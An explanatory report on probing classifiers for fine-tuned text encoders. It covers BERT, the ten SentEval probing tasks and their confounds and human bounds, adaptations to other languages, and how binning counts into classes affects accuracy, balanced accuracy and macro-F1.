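# Probing classifiers for fine-tuned text encoders: SentEval-style tests and their pitfalls

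## What a probing classifier is and what it is meant to show

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger neural network to find out whether those vectors carry information about a simple property of the input. The larger network does not change during training. In language research, the input is usually a sentence, and the property might be its length or the tense of its main verb. If the probe predicts the property well on sentences outside its training data, researchers conclude that the vectors carry information about it.

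The method is widely used. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntactic knowledge in language models, covers 147 studies that use it. SentEval, a public toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors, is a common source of tests. It has ten probing tasks, each of which tests for one such property. Researchers often run these tasks, or tasks modelled on them, on a network before and after further training for a particular job. If accuracy stays level, they conclude that the network kept the property, and if it drops, that the network lost it. These conclusions rest on several assumptions, which are easiest to find by following one sentence through the whole procedure.

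### From a sentence to a set of vectors

An encoder is a network that turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT's software first splits a text into tokens, which are words and word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It splits the sentence "The dogs barked." into four tokens, counting the full stop, if the vocabulary contains all three words; it would split a rarer word into several pieces. The software then adds a classification marker at the front and a separator at the end, which makes six tokens.

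In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, each token starts out as a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the sum of three others: one for the token's identity, one for its position, and one for the text segment it belongs to, since BERT can also take two texts at once. The six vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which computes six new vectors, every one of them from all six old ones. So after the first layer, the vector for "dogs" can depend on "barked", and the vector for the front marker, which stands for no word, can depend on the whole sentence. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The 12 layers produce 72 hidden states for "The dogs barked.", or 55,296 numbers, and no one can tell by looking at them whether the tense is encoded there, or where.

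Pre-training sets the layers' weights, the roughly 110 million adjustable numbers in BERT-base that determine how the layers behave. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, chose 15% of the tokens at random and replaced most of those with a mask marker. They trained the network to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. If "barked" were hidden, the network would have to predict it from "The dogs" and the full stop. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither objective uses tense labels, so whether the hidden states carry tense has to be tested by experiment.

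Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task with labelled examples. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, a developer adds one output layer on top of the front marker's last hidden state and trains on labelled reviews. This training updates all the weights in both the encoder and the new layer. Afterwards, "The dogs barked." still yields 72 hidden states, but with different values.

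People still build and fine-tune encoders, though BERT is old by the field's standards. *NeoMME* (2026) lists ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT among BERT's successors, with longer inputs and wider language coverage. It also cites Ettin, which compared encoders with text-generating models of matched shape and training. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the text-generating models did better at generation. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), an overview of the model families, still recommends encoders when the input is bounded and the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score.

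### A probing study, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT still encodes the tense of a sentence's main verb after fine-tuning on film reviews. The researcher first collects sentences and labels each one with its tense. "The dogs barked." gets the label *past* and "The dogs bark." gets *present*. Below, s is a sentence and t is its label, and a probing task is a set of such pairs whose labels all record the same property.

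The pairs are split into three sets. Researchers fit the probe on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the probe, such as those trained for shorter or longer, and report accuracy on the test set. They must not use the test set in the first two stages, because a probe chosen for its score on certain sentences will look better on them than on new ones. The SentEval tasks come with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 each for validation and testing. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) follows this usual procedure with sets of the same sizes. It trains each probe for 15 passes over the data, keeps the version with the best validation accuracy, and scores only that version on the test set.

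Next the researcher freezes the encoder, which means that its weights stay fixed from here on. The reason, as Starace, Papakostas and colleagues explain in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), is that all the learning then happens in the probe, so that whatever information the probe finds must already have been in the encoder's output. Every sentence goes through the frozen encoder, and the researcher takes the hidden states at one layer and combines them into one vector by a pooling rule, for example by averaging all six. This gives

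r = f(s)

where f stands for the encoder, the chosen layer and the pooling rule together. For BERT-base, r has 768 numbers however long the sentence is.

The probe g maps r to a predicted label. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the numbers in r plus a constant, Wr + b, and picks the label with the highest score. For two tenses, it learns 2 × 768 weights and two constants, a total of 1,538 numbers, compared with the encoder's 110 million. A property that a linear probe can recover is called linearly decodable. Some studies use a slightly larger probe. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) runs four SentEval tasks in English, French and Chinese, averaging the hidden states and feeding the result to a small network with a hidden layer of 128 units.

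The test score is the share of test sentences for which the prediction g(f(s)) equals the true label t. It means little on its own, so it is usually compared first with the majority baseline, the accuracy obtained by always giving the most frequent label. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) showed why this comparison matters. They trained a system to translate English into French, ran 10,000 other English sentences through its encoder, and trained a linear probe on 9,000 of the resulting vectors to tell active sentences from passive ones. On the remaining 1,000, the probe reached 92.8%. Most of the sentences were active, so always answering "active" would have scored 82.8%, with 172 errors to the probe's 72. The same experiment on a network trained to reproduce its English input gave 82.7%, which is slightly below the baseline and therefore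 no evidence that the network's vectors encode whether a sentence is active or passive.

A probe can also score well above the majority baseline without showing that the encoder learned much in training. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested an English–French translation encoder on the SentEval tense task, where the baseline is 50%. The trained encoder gave 89.5% accuracy, and the same architecture with random weights and pretrained word vectors gave 89.2%, so nearly all of the accuracy was available without training the encoder.

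For the question about fine-tuning, the researcher goes through the whole procedure again with the fine-tuned encoder, f′. The sentences, labels, layer and pooling rule stay the same. The probe does not: the researcher trains a new one, g′, on the new vectors, because fine-tuning may have moved the information to other directions in the vector where the old probe's weights would miss it. The result is a difference,

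Δ = accuracy of g′ on f′ − accuracy of g on f.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, used 390 linear probes to compare BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. One task is to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped. With the vector of BERT's first token, [CLS], as input, average accuracy in the upper six layers rose by 4.73 points after fine-tuning on grammaticality judgements and fell by 4.63 points after fine-tuning on film reviews. These changes measure how well a linear probe can detect the swap from that vector, which is not enough to show that the encoder as a whole gained or lost a sense of word order. This report therefore calls a property *retained* if a specified probe, using a specified layer and pooling rule, still recovers it at a stated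 accuracy after fine-tuning.

### Where the method came from

Starace and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues with introducing the idea. Belinkov (2021), in the critical survey *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two studies from 2015, a year before Shi and colleagues' work, that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Shi and colleagues gave the approach its purpose for sentence encoders. Unlike older translation systems, neural ones had no grammar built in, and a probe could test whether the network had picked up grammar as a by-product.

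Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, turned this into a general method for comparing sentence vectors. They tested for sentence length, the presence of a given word, and which of two words came first. Their premise was that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from the vector, "then this property is not encoded in the representation", or at least not in a useful way. Their results show that a probe can succeed even on a property that the encoder discards by design. Averaging word vectors discards word order, yet probes on such averages got the order of two words right up to 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Adi and colleagues attributed this to the tendency of some words to precede others in natural language.

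In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to study how a network computes its answer, a more ambitious goal than finding out what its vectors contain. They trained small networks to work out sums written in words, such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )", one symbol at a time. They then asked whether the best network worked out each bracket separately and stored the intermediate results, or kept a running total. Partway through (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), just after the 3, the bracket-by-bracket method holds −1 and the running total is 6. They trained linear probes to predict each method's sequence of values from the hidden states. On 5,000 long expressions, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and at only 0.52 with the bracket results,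 so they concluded that the network roughly keeps a running total.

Conneau and colleagues then published the SentEval tasks, which are still in use. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) applies eight of the ten to a new kind of sentence encoder and describes probing as a standard approach. Belinkov's survey reviewed the doubts about probing that had built up after the tasks were published. It points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe, the probing dataset, the model, and the model's training data. Belinkov also criticizes the literature for using words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without exact definitions. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes from the survey that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control, and that failure to find a property is weak evidence of its absence.

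### The inference in five premises

Conneau and colleagues reason that if a tense probe succeeds, the encoder is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates". Mosbach and colleagues apply this reasoning to fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds or removes linguistic knowledge, probing accuracy should rise or fall accordingly. They then argue that accuracy could also change for other reasons. Other studies infer a change in what a model encodes from a change in accuracy without discussing whether the inference holds. *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (2025) probed translation models layer by layer for information that bears on the choice of the passive in Chinese. It reports that fine-tuning caused two layers of a decoder, the part that writes the translation, to contain less of that information, based on a drop in probe accuracy at those layers.

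Written out in full for the film-review example, the argument needs five premises.

1. The task isolates the property. A probe that answers *past* for "The dogs barked." responds to the tense of the main verb, and not to something else that goes along with past tense in the dataset.

2. The pooled vector represents the encoder fairly. The probe sees 768 numbers, from one layer and one pooling rule, and the conclusion is about a network that produced 72 hidden states for the same sentence.

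3. The accuracy comes from the vector and not from the probe. The probe reads out a distinction that is already there and does not construct or memorise it from 100,000 labelled examples, a worry that researchers check with control tasks, in which the labels are random.

4. A change in accuracy after fine-tuning is a change in what is encoded. If Δ is negative, the encoder's vectors carry less information about tense than before, and if Δ is near zero they carry about as much.

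5. What is encoded matters to the model's behaviour. The film-review classifier makes some use of tense if its vectors contain it, and does without it if they do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats this as a separate question that probing alone cannot settle.

Any one of the premises can fail even when the other four hold. How many a study needs depends on the claim being made. A claim that one layer of BERT encodes tense requires premises 1 to 3. A claim that fine-tuning removed tense also requires premise 4, and only a claim about how the fine-tuned model classifies film reviews requires all five.

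## The ten SentEval probing tasks and how they were built

Whether a task isolates its property (Premise 1) depends on where the sentences come from, how they are labeled, and which shortcuts the designers ruled out. Conneau and colleagues made these choices for the SentEval probing tasks in 2018, and anyone who reuses the datasets inherits them.

The name SentEval covers two sets of tasks. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) presents a toolkit with 17 downstream tasks, which are practical applications such as sorting film reviews, detecting paraphrases and matching captions to images. The ten probing tasks were added to the toolkit later. For either set, the user supplies a function that turns sentences into vectors, and the toolkit usually trains and scores a classifier on them. A probing score is tied to one property, whereas a vector might do well on film reviews because it carries vocabulary,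 negation or something else, and the score does not show which. *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (2019) makes the same distinction between the toolkit and the probing tasks. A report that fine-tuning "lowered SentEval scores" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the set.

### Criteria and source sentences

Conneau and colleagues set four criteria for a probing task. Its only input should be a single sentence vector. Adi and colleagues had also given the probe word vectors in two of their three tests, so those results did not depend on the sentence vector alone. It should be possible to build a large training set, in case only a bigger probe can learn the way the property is encoded. The dataset should control for nuisance variables, such as sentence length or telltale words, that correlate with the label and let a probe succeed even if the vector does not encode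 the property. Finally, the tasks should cover an interesting range of linguistic properties, though Conneau and colleagues did not claim that their ten were exhaustive.

All the sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus, a large collection of mostly fiction, and have 5 to 28 words. Each task has 120,000 sentences, too many to label by hand, so the grammatical labels come from the Stanford Parser, a program that assigns each word a part of speech and groups the words into a tree of phrases. The designers aimed to give every label the same number of sentences, but the numbers are slightly uneven in the sentence length and tree depth tasks.

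BERT's pre-training text included the collection of books that the test sentences come from, so BERT may have been trained on many of them in their original form. That could help it detect altered sentences. This overlap matters less when comparing an encoder before and after fine-tuning, because both versions had the same pre-training.

### The ten tasks

Two tasks test surface properties of the sentence and require no grammatical knowledge. In SentLen, the probe predicts which of six ranges the sentence's length falls into. A sentence that begins "She had not come all this way to let one stupid wagon" has the label 21–25. Length is the variable that probing tasks usually need to control for, so SentLen needs little control beyond the sizes of the classes. In WC (word content), the probe predicts which of 1,000 medium-frequency words the sentence contains. The label for "Helen took a pen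 from her purse and wrote something" is *wrote*. Every sentence contains exactly one of these words, so there is one right answer and the probe needs no word vector as a second input.

Three tasks concern syntax. For BShift, or bigram shift, the designers swapped two neighbouring words in half of the sentences, as in "This new was information." The probe has to tell altered sentences from intact ones, and it can't do so from a list of the words alone because swapping leaves the set of words unchanged. In TreeDepth, the probe predicts the number of levels between the top of the parse tree and its deepest word, from 5 to 12. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so the designers sampled sentences to remove the correlation between length and depth. For example, a sentence that begins "But right now, for the time being, my past, my fears" has 22 tokens, counting punctuation, but a depth of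 only 5. In TopConst, the probe predicts the sequence of phrases directly below the top of the tree. "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine." consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. The 19 most common sequences each have a label, and all others share a twentieth. The classes are equal in size so that the most common sequence doesn't dominate.

The remaining five tasks make up the semantic group. Tense records the tense of the main clause's verb. SubjNum records whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural, so "The hobbits waited patiently." is *plural*. ObjNum does the same for the direct object, so "The dogs chased two cats." is also *plural*. In all three tasks, no target word appears as a target in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. If "barked" is the main verb of a training sentence, it is not the main verb of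 any test sentence, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising a list of past-tense forms.

In SOMO, short for semantic odd man out, the probe has to detect whether a noun or verb has been replaced with another. One altered sentence contains the words "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". The bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) that the new word forms are about as frequent in the corpus as the original ones, so the probe cannot detect the replacement just by spotting a rare pair. In CoordInv, or coordination inversion, the probe has to detect whether the order of two joined clauses has been reversed, as it was in half of the sentences. The original "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one" has an altered version that begins "I can still feel each one". Clause lengths are balanced, so the probe cannot rely on, say, the shorter clause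 usually coming first.

### Baselines and the human bound

Conneau and colleagues tested three encoder architectures, both untrained and after each of seven kinds of training, and compared them with simpler methods and an estimate of the best score a person could reach. The most successful architecture was BiLSTM-max, which reads a sentence in both directions, produces a vector for each word, and keeps the largest value at each position across those vectors. The table gives accuracies in per cent from the July 2018 revision of their paper. "Word counts" is a classifier that sees only which words occur, and "averaged vectors" is the mean of pretrained word vectors. "Translation" is BiLSTM-max trained to translate into French, and "parsing" is BiLSTM-max trained to output parse trees.

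| Task | Majority baseline | Word counts | Averaged vectors | Untrained BiLSTM-max | Translation | Parsing | Human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 20.0 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 100 |
| WC | 0.5 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 100 |
| TreeDepth | 17.9 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 84.0 |
| TopConst | 5.0 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| BShift | 50.0 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 98.0 |
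| Tense | 50.0 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| SubjNum | 50.0 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| ObjNum | 50.0 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| SOMO | 50.0 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| CoordInv | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 85.0 |

Another baseline gives the classifier only the sentence length, which directly checks some of the controls. It scores 18.1% on TreeDepth, where the majority baseline scores 17.9%, and 50.0% on CoordInv, so length alone is almost useless for both tasks. It scores 56.5% on Tense, evidently because past and present sentences differ somewhat in length, and the design does not correct for that.

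The last column contains three kinds of estimate. The 100% for SentLen and WC assumes that a patient person could always find the answer. For the five tasks with labels from the parser, one of the researchers checked 200 test sentences per task, and the bound is the share with correct labels. The 85.0% for Tense means that about 15% of the labels in the sample were wrong. For the other three tasks, crowd workers judged whether sentences were acceptable, because an altered sentence is sometimes still acceptable. Conneau and colleagues collected at least ten judgments for each of 1,000 sentences per task, then kept only those from workers who had rated at least ten control sentences with 90% accuracy. That left an average of 12 judgments per sentence for BShift but only 2.9 for CoordInv and 2.5 for SOMO, so the last two bounds are majority votes among two or three people.

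### Do the tasks isolate their properties?

Tense most clearly shows that a probe can do well on a task without detecting the property the task is meant to test. Probes on averaged word vectors score 89.1%, even though an average cannot show which verb belongs to the main clause. They cannot be relying on memorised verb forms, because the training and test sets have different target words. Instead, they can infer the main verb's tense from the other verbs, since verbs in a sentence tend to agree in tense. In 95.2% of the Tense test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. The corresponding figures are 75.9% for SubjNum and 78.7% for ObjNum.

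Conneau and colleagues regard this as natural redundancy in language, not a flaw in the dataset. This is reasonable, since a vector that records the prevailing tense does carry information about tense, but the redundancy limits what can be concluded from the scores. Only about 480 of the 10,000 test sentences distinguish the tense of the main verb from the tense of most verbs, so an encoder could get all of them wrong and lose less than five points. Scores on Tense also fall in a narrow range, with the untrained, translation and parsing encoders all between 89% and 91%. In *RuSentEval*, Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues (2021) got 87.3% to 89.1% from the best layers of five multilingual transformers, the same type of network as BERT. Errors in the labels probably hold all of these scores down. If an encoder scores 89% before and after fine-tuning, a probe can still recover the prevailing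 tense, but the result is weak evidence about anything finer.

The SOMO results are harder to explain. BiLSTM-max scores 73.3% with random weights and 73.2% after training on translation into French. Random weights cannot encode which nouns make sense in which sentences. The network receives pre-trained word vectors, but averages of such vectors give only 54.2%. Position does not help either, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggest that something in the architecture is responsible but do not settle the question.

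BiLSTM-last, which uses the network's final states instead of the maximum over all words, scores 51.1% untrained and 52.0% after training on French. So the advantage comes with taking the maximum, which preserves extreme values that a single unusual word might produce. The word-count classifier scores 38.0%, far below chance, so particular words do predict the label, but in the wrong direction. This is probably because the designers did not repeat replacements across the splits, so a word that marks altered sentences in training may appear mostly in intact sentences in the test set.

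The untrained network also makes different mistakes from people. Among the sentences that crowd workers had judged, it labelled 83% as altered when only 52% were, so at least 31% of its answers were wrong. People erred the other way and accepted 62% of the sentences as intact. With linear probes on averaged hidden states, the five transformers of Mikhailov and colleagues reach 56.1% to 62.3% on SOMO, while a linear probe on the untrained BiLSTM-max reaches 73.0%. The comparison is not clean because the pooling rules differ. Still, it seems likely that part of the score comes from how the designers chose the replacement words, since a test of what is plausible should not rank a random network above five pre-trained ones.

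Parser errors in the labels can inflate an encoder's score. Conneau and colleagues' Seq2Tree encoder, which outputs parse trees, learned from the output of the same parser that labelled five of the tasks, and it beats the human bound on four of them. On ObjNum it scores 95.1%, although a probe that always gave the linguistically correct answer would score only about 86.5%, because the parser mislabels about 13.5% of the sentences. To reach 95.1%, the probe must give the parser's wrong answer on at least 8.6% of all sentences, which is nearly two thirds of the parser's errors. Conneau and colleagues conclude that the encoder learned to mimic those errors.

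A score can exceed the bound by chance rather than mimicry, because each bound comes from 200 checked sentences and is uncertain by about five points either way. Averaged word vectors exceed the Tense bound by 4.1 points, which could be chance, but their 8.6-point excess on ObjNum is too large to be chance. Mimicry can also affect fine-tuning results. If someone fine-tunes an encoder on parser output, a rise in its scores on these five tasks may partly reflect how one parser labels sentences.

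SentLen has exact labels, so premise 1 is as safe there as anywhere, but its results are still easy to misread. Conneau and colleagues probed BiLSTM-max after every pass through its translation data and found that SentLen accuracy fell as training went on, while WC accuracy kept rising. They suggest that a model tends to forget superficial features like length as it captures deeper linguistic properties. Compared with the untrained network, however, the fully trained French encoder is better at SentLen (80.1% against 73.3%) and much worse at WC (58.3% against 88.8%). Most of the change evidently happened before the first measurement, so whether training seems to have removed length or word content depends on the starting point used for comparison.

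Low accuracy on WC does not mean that the words are missing, either. The same architecture, trained to reproduce its input sentence, scores 99.1% on SentLen and 17.5% on WC. It has to preserve the words in some form to reproduce the sentence, and Conneau and colleagues suspect that it stores them in a way the probe cannot easily read.

### Probing scores and practical usefulness

Conneau and colleagues also asked whether sentence vectors that do well on a probing task do well in applications. Using more than 40 kinds of vector, they computed the rank correlation between each probing task and each downstream task. A high positive value means the vectors rank in roughly the same order on both. WC correlated positively with every downstream task, and SOMO and CoordInv correlated positively with the next largest number. SentLen correlated negatively with most downstream tasks, and TopConst and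 the two number tasks correlated negatively with several tests of sentiment and sentence similarity.

Conneau et al. (2018) inferred from the Word Content (WC) result that current downstream tasks do not need very abstract knowledge, since knowing which words occur helps a lot. Their conference slides also raise the possibility that the field was using the wrong downstream tasks. They did not infer that a better probing score makes a better encoder. The slides say that sentence vectors "need not be good on probing tasks", and the paper says that the tasks are meant for exploring what encoders capture, not as a target for new models.

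Conneau and colleagues found that the best training for downstream use was natural language inference, in which a model learns whether one sentence follows from another. Their supplement reports that a BiLSTM-max encoder trained this way scored 84.5% on a downstream test of inference, compared with 79.3% for one trained on French translation. On the TopConst probing task, the inference encoder did worse, scoring 70.5% compared with 81.9% for the translation encoder.

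The correlations also do not show that a downstream classifier uses the probed property. Many of the vectors come from the same few architectures and training objectives, and an objective can raise or lower both probing and downstream scores. Training to output parse trees, for instance, gives poor results on both WC and film reviews. Since the researchers did not fine-tune the encoders for the downstream tasks, the correlations also do not show which properties matter for a fine-tuned encoder.

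### Adapting the tasks to other languages

The procedure is automatic, so in principle anyone with a parser and enough text can repeat it in another language, but the results depend on how well the English controls work in that language.

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019), in *Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings*, built nine matching tasks for English and Polish. They took both sets from a corpus of translated texts to keep genre and style similar, and used 75,000 sentences for training and 7,500 each for validation and testing. They replaced phrase trees with dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, in an annotation scheme shared by many languages. TreeDepth became the depth of the dependency tree. Word order is freer in Polish, so they replaced the ordered phrases of TopConst with an unordered collection of the grammatical relations attached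 to the main predicate. They added tasks for the passive and for sentence type, and kept the rule that separates target words across the splits.

They dropped BShift because swapping neighbouring words in Polish often gives another acceptable sentence. They admit that the evidence was slight. They altered one sentence in several ways, and Polish speakers accepted most of the versions. Changing the annotation scheme can also change the property a task tests, even when the task keeps its name. In their example, "She has starred with many leading actors." is labelled *past* because the rule is based on the participle "starred", although "has" is present tense.

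Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska's results show the same problem as Seq2Tree's. Vectors from a dependency parser scored highest on almost every probing task, for example 94.7% on English ObjNum, against 86.9% for averaged BERT vectors. Because the parser that produced the labels used virtually the same neural model, they call this a kind of "information leak" and leave those vectors out of their ranking. On English WC, the same vectors scored at most 11.1%, close to Seq2Tree's 10.3%.

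In *Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders*, Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues rebuilt nine of the ten tasks from Wikipedia in French, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Finnish, with a new English set for comparison. They left out TopConst because encyclopaedia sentences vary too little in structure. They could not find enough sentences with the rarer constructions, especially in Turkish and Finnish, so they used smaller datasets for these. Differences between languages in this study may partly reflect how much training data the probe had or how good the parser was.

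The study also shows how easily a comparison can be confounded. On WC, BERT and a related encoder, XLM, scored close to zero in every language. Ravishankar and colleagues took this as evidence that networks that process text word by word preserve such details better than transformers do. But they used only the first token's vector for BERT and an average over all tokens for the word-by-word network. With averaged vectors and a linear probe, Mikhailov and colleagues got 92.6% on English WC from the first layer of multilingual BERT. XLM did worse than the other encoders on nearly every task, which Ravishankar and colleagues attributed to its training on translated sentence pairs. The version they tested had also been fine-tuned on natural language inference, so either kind of training could explain its low scores.

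The Russian suite RuSentEval is the most thorough of these adaptations. Mikhailov and colleagues also criticized the earlier ones, because they found Russian sentences in previous BShift datasets that were labeled as having wrong word order but were grammatical. One, from X-Probe, means "Phaedra later hanged herself, and Theseus unraveled the truth." A probe cannot learn to detect bad word order from such examples, and a low score would wrongly suggest that the encoder is insensitive to it.

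Their replacement, NShift, alters only patterns in which a different order is an error, such as a preposition and its noun. The suite has 14 tasks of the original size, including new ones for grammatical gender, verbal aspect and sentences without a subject. For the semantic tasks, they removed sentences whose target word could belong to more than one part of speech. The best layer of the encoder XLM-R scores 86.9% on NShift, close to its 85.7% on English BShift, so the task works in both languages with suitable rules. All five encoders score between 98.2% and 99.8% on the tense of the Russian predicate, about ten points above their English results. This does not necessarily mean that they represent Russian tense better, because Russian marks tense clearly on the verb, simple baselines also do well on most of the Russian semantic tasks, and the English labels contain too many errors to allow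 a score of 99%.

### The tasks in 2026

Researchers now also apply the tasks to large text-generating models. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* trains linear probes at every layer of six models from the OPT and Pythia families, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It uses the last token's hidden state, because each token in these models can draw only on earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole sentence. Accuracy on the semantic tasks peaks in the middle layers, while accuracy on the surface tasks falls from layer to layer. The paper presents this as evidence that the middle layers build up abstract meaning, which would explain why they are best at predicting brain activity.

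How strongly the result supports a claim about meaning depends on which tasks count as semantic. Averages of word vectors already score around 80% or more on three of the five tasks in the original semantic group (Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum). Conneau and colleagues themselves called the boundary between the syntactic and semantic groups somewhat arbitrary. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska dropped the distinction, and Ravishankar and colleagues doubt that Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum are truly semantic. A peak on SOMO or CoordInv would be more relevant to meaning than a peak on Tense, though SOMO has the problems described above.

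*Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* probes a sentence encoder that takes word vectors from an existing language model, such as RoBERTa or Llama, and combines them two at a time in the order given by the sentence's parse tree. The encoder is trained partly to predict whether a node in the tree is a noun phrase, a verb phrase or something else. Because it receives the parse tree as input, a high score on TreeDepth or TopConst would show that the final vectors preserve syntactic structure, but not that the encoder had inferred that structure from the words.

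## Counts as class labels: bins, balance and baselines

Two of the ten SentEval tasks, SentLen and TreeDepth, have labels based on a number. Researchers who build their own tasks can use other numbers, such as the distance between subject and verb or the count of named entities (people, places, organisations) in a sentence. The probes described so far predict one of a fixed set of labels, so researchers have to group the numbers into classes. How they group them determines what an accuracy of 75% means and whether a drop after fine-tuning is large or small.

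### From a number to a class

The simplest method gives every value its own class. TreeDepth does this for depths 5 to 12, which makes eight classes. This method works only if the range is short and each value has enough examples.

Equal-width bins each cover the same number of values. Conneau and colleagues describe the SentLen bins as equal-width. Sentences have 5 to 28 words, so six bins would cover four lengths each, although the published label 21–25 covers five. With fixed bins, a label means the same thing in every corpus. But the bins rarely fill evenly, because most corpora have far more 10-word sentences than 27-word ones, so the designers have to balance the classes by sampling.

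Equal-frequency binning places the cut points so that each bin holds the same number of examples. The cut points therefore depend on the corpus, so "long" may start at 15 words in a novel and at 25 in an encyclopaedia. Many sentences also have the same count and must go into the same bin, which limits how many equal bins are possible. If half the sentences contain no entity, for example, there can be at most two.

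*How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) added a task called SV-Dist, in which the probe predicts how far the main verb is from its subject. In "The delivery was very late" the distance is 1. The bins are 1, 2–4, 5–7, 8–12, and an open top bin for 13 or more. The top bin groups distances that are too rare to form their own classes, but it gives a distance of 13 the same label as a distance of 40.

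### What the classes leave out

Any bin wider than one value discards the differences between the values in it. Sentences of 9 and 12 words share a SentLen label, but sentences of 12 and 13 words do not. If a vector records length to within a word or so, the probe will therefore make errors near the cut points and almost none elsewhere.

Treating counts as classes also discards their order. A standard classifier treats the labels as unrelated, so labeling a 9-word sentence as 5–8 words is penalized as heavily as labeling a 28-word sentence that way. Conneau and colleagues' French translation encoder scores 51.7% on TreeDepth. The score would be the same whether every wrong prediction missed by one level or most missed by four, even though the encoder would represent depth quite well only in the first case.

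A linear probe can still separate the classes even though it ignores their order. Suppose a weighted sum x of the numbers in the vector equals the sentence length, and three bins have the scores 0, x − 8.5 and 2x − 21. The first score is highest up to 8 words, the second from 9 to 12, and the third from 13 upwards. More bins can be added with steeper lines. This is why a linear classifier with length as its only input scores 100% on SentLen. However, a linear probe can assign each class only one unbroken range of x, so it could not decode a class made of scattered values, such as all even lengths, from x alone.

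Regression suits a count better than classification when the count has many distinct values and the size of an error matters. The probe predicts the number, and the researcher reports its average error alongside the error from always predicting the same value. Hupkes and colleagues used regression probes for running totals. A linear regression assumes that the count grows evenly along some direction in the vector space, and if it minimises squared error, a few extreme counts can dominate the fit.

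If the vector preserves the order of the counts but not their spacing, a rank-based score is more suitable. Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 when the predictions are in the same order as the true counts. It would still equal 1 if that order were preserved but sentences of 25 and 28 words lay closer together than sentences of 5 and 8. Classes remain the natural choice when the question is categorical, such as whether a sentence has any entities, or when the result must be comparable with published SentEval scores.

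### One probe, several scores

In a set of 10,000 sentences labelled by their number of entities, 5,000 might have none, 2,500 one, 1,250 two, 700 three and 550 four or more. If the vectors record only whether a sentence has any entities, the most accurate probe predicts 0 when there are none and 1 otherwise, since one is the most common count among the rest. It labels the two largest classes correctly and every other sentence wrongly, so its accuracy is 75%.

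Among the 5,000 sentences with entities, the probe is right exactly half the time, as it would be if it always predicted 1. So the result is not good evidence that the vectors encode the number of entities, even though it is above the majority baseline of 50%.

Downsampling discards examples at random until every class is as small as the smallest. Here that leaves 550 sentences per class, or 2,750 in all. The vectors, the probe and its predictions stay the same, but the predictions are right for 1,100 of the remaining sentences, so accuracy falls to 40%, against a baseline of 20%.

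Balanced accuracy gives the same result without discarding test data. It is the average of the recalls across classes, where a class's recall is the share of its examples that the probe labels correctly. Here the recalls are 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, so the balanced accuracy is 40%.

Macro-F1 also gives every class equal weight, but it averages F1, the harmonic mean of a class's recall and its precision (the share of predictions of that class that are correct). The probe predicts 1 for 5,000 sentences and is right for 2,500, so precision for that class is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 66.7%. Macro-F1 is (100 + 66.7 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 33.3%. On the downsampled set, precision for that class falls to 25% and macro-F1 to 28%. Macro-F1 scores from test sets with different mixes of classes are therefore not comparable, whereas balanced accuracy depends only on the probe's recall for each class.

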